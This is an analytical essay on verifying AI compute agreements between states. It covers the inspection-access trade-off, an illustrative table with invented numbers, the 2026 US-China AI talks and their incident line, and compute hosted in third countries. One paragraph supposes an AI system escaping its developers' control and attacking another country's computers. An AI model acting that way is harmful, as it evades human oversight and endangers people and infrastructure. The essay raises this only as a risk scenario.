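Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often cannot agree on inspections because access that would expose cheating would also help an enemy attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the inspected state safe. They find that this problem undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

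Iraq had good reason to worry about inspections. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British air strikes in December 1998 hit some of those services. This offers another answer to David Lake's question of why Saddam did not do more to prove that he had disarmed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off might apply to compute. Suppose a secret project stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.56, the threshold in the earlier example of hidden investment. Suppose also a state will reject any agreement that would let a surprise attack destroy more than 40 per cent of its compute.

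| Access | Chance of finding a secret project | Compute a surprise attack could destroy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 20% | Cheating is worthwhile |
| Visits to declared sites | 0.45 | 35% | Cheating is worthwhile |
| Unannounced visits anywhere | 0.65 | 60% | The state refuses |
| Devices that report only total use | 0.60 | 35% | Agreement is possible |

Visits alone cannot produce an agreement here, because the access that would deter cheating is too dangerous to accept. Devices that confirm how much compute a state is using, without revealing what each site is doing, would avoid this problem if they worked.

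The trade-off may be less severe for data centres than for mobile missiles, because a large data centre cannot move and satellites have probably already found it. But an inspector could still learn which building was training the most advanced model and how its networks and cooling systems worked, which would help a saboteur. The inspected state would also fear losing technical secrets.

Alliances affect how much access a state can tolerate. If a defence pact made an attack much less likely, a state might accept the risk of losing 60 per cent of its compute to a surprise attack and allow unannounced visits. Loosening the pact could then make its members easier to attack and less willing to show what they are building.

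### The talks of 2026

The United States and China began to set up formal talks on AI in 2026, but the measures they have announced do not include counting chips or inspecting data centres. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a regular dialogue and an "incident line" for reporting AI safety incidents, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at a summit in Washington. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected them to begin by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

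On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

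The incident line could still reduce the risk of war in one situation. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, that country's government could mistake this for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning might prevent the mistake if the government believed it, but a state that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would also have a reason to report an accident.

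If the two sides share methods for testing models, each learns how the other looks for dangers, but not how strong the other's unreleased models are. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued a rule requiring data centres to check their customers. For now, it is likely to learn more about China's rented compute from that rule than from shared testing methods. China has no say in the rule and has threatened countermeasures.

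### When partners host the compute

A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company, run on Taiwanese-made chips and serve a Chinese company. Washington and Beijing could each count the centre towards its own strength. About 36 per cent of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate depends on arrangements of this kind, so the choices of a few host governments matter to both powers.

Moving a project to a third country can make it harder to detect. In the earlier example of hidden investment, a 0.6 chance of proof was enough to prevent war. If the move reduced that chance to 0.5, the probability of war would be 49 per cent. But the host country can also inform the rival. If the host reported one in five of the projects that other methods miss, the chance of proof would return to 0.6.

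How much a host country knows about its data centres depends partly on its own rules. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Malaysia does not have to pass this information on, but the new American rule allows import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and it requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Asianet Newsable reports that officials will consider how well each country cooperates on enforcement when deciding on those licences. This could be awkward for a government hedging between the two powers, since it would anger one by sharing the data and the other by withholding it.

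Compute in another country is also easier to lose. If every host ended access, China's total would fall from about 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, possibly within hours. Japan, which has a defence pact with the United States, would be a likely candidate to end access in a crisis. China's rented chips are therefore less threatening than the same number at home, and the United States could act against them without using force. However, because China could expect to lose more than a third of its compute as soon as a confrontation began, it would have to carry out any plan that depended on the rented chips before then.

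A host that refused to cut off access could become a target itself. In 1969 the United States began secretly bombing officially neutral Cambodia because North Vietnamese forces had bases there. A cyberattack on a foreign data centre would be less drastic, but it might damage other customers' systems, including those of companies from the attacker's own country. If the host had a defence pact with a third state, an attack meant to stop one AI project could bring that state into the conflict.

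These possibilities complicate Benson and Smith's model, which assumes that the target anticipates the shift in power. A hosting agreement may involve no treaty or troops, and the rival may not recognize it as a shift in power. Suppose a secret hosting agreement raises one state's payoff from war from 0.4 to 0.6. A rival that knew this would offer 0.6 of the prize and avoid war. A rival that did not know would offer 0.4, and the state with the hidden compute would do better by fighting.

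That state could reveal the agreement to get a better offer, but this would expose the host to pressure or attack. The rival also might not believe the claim, because a state with no hidden compute would have the same reason to make it. A rival could also attack because it suspects an agreement that does not exist. In the earlier example of an alliance that takes time to form, it would attack early if it suspected an agreement with a 40 per cent chance of taking effect in each period.
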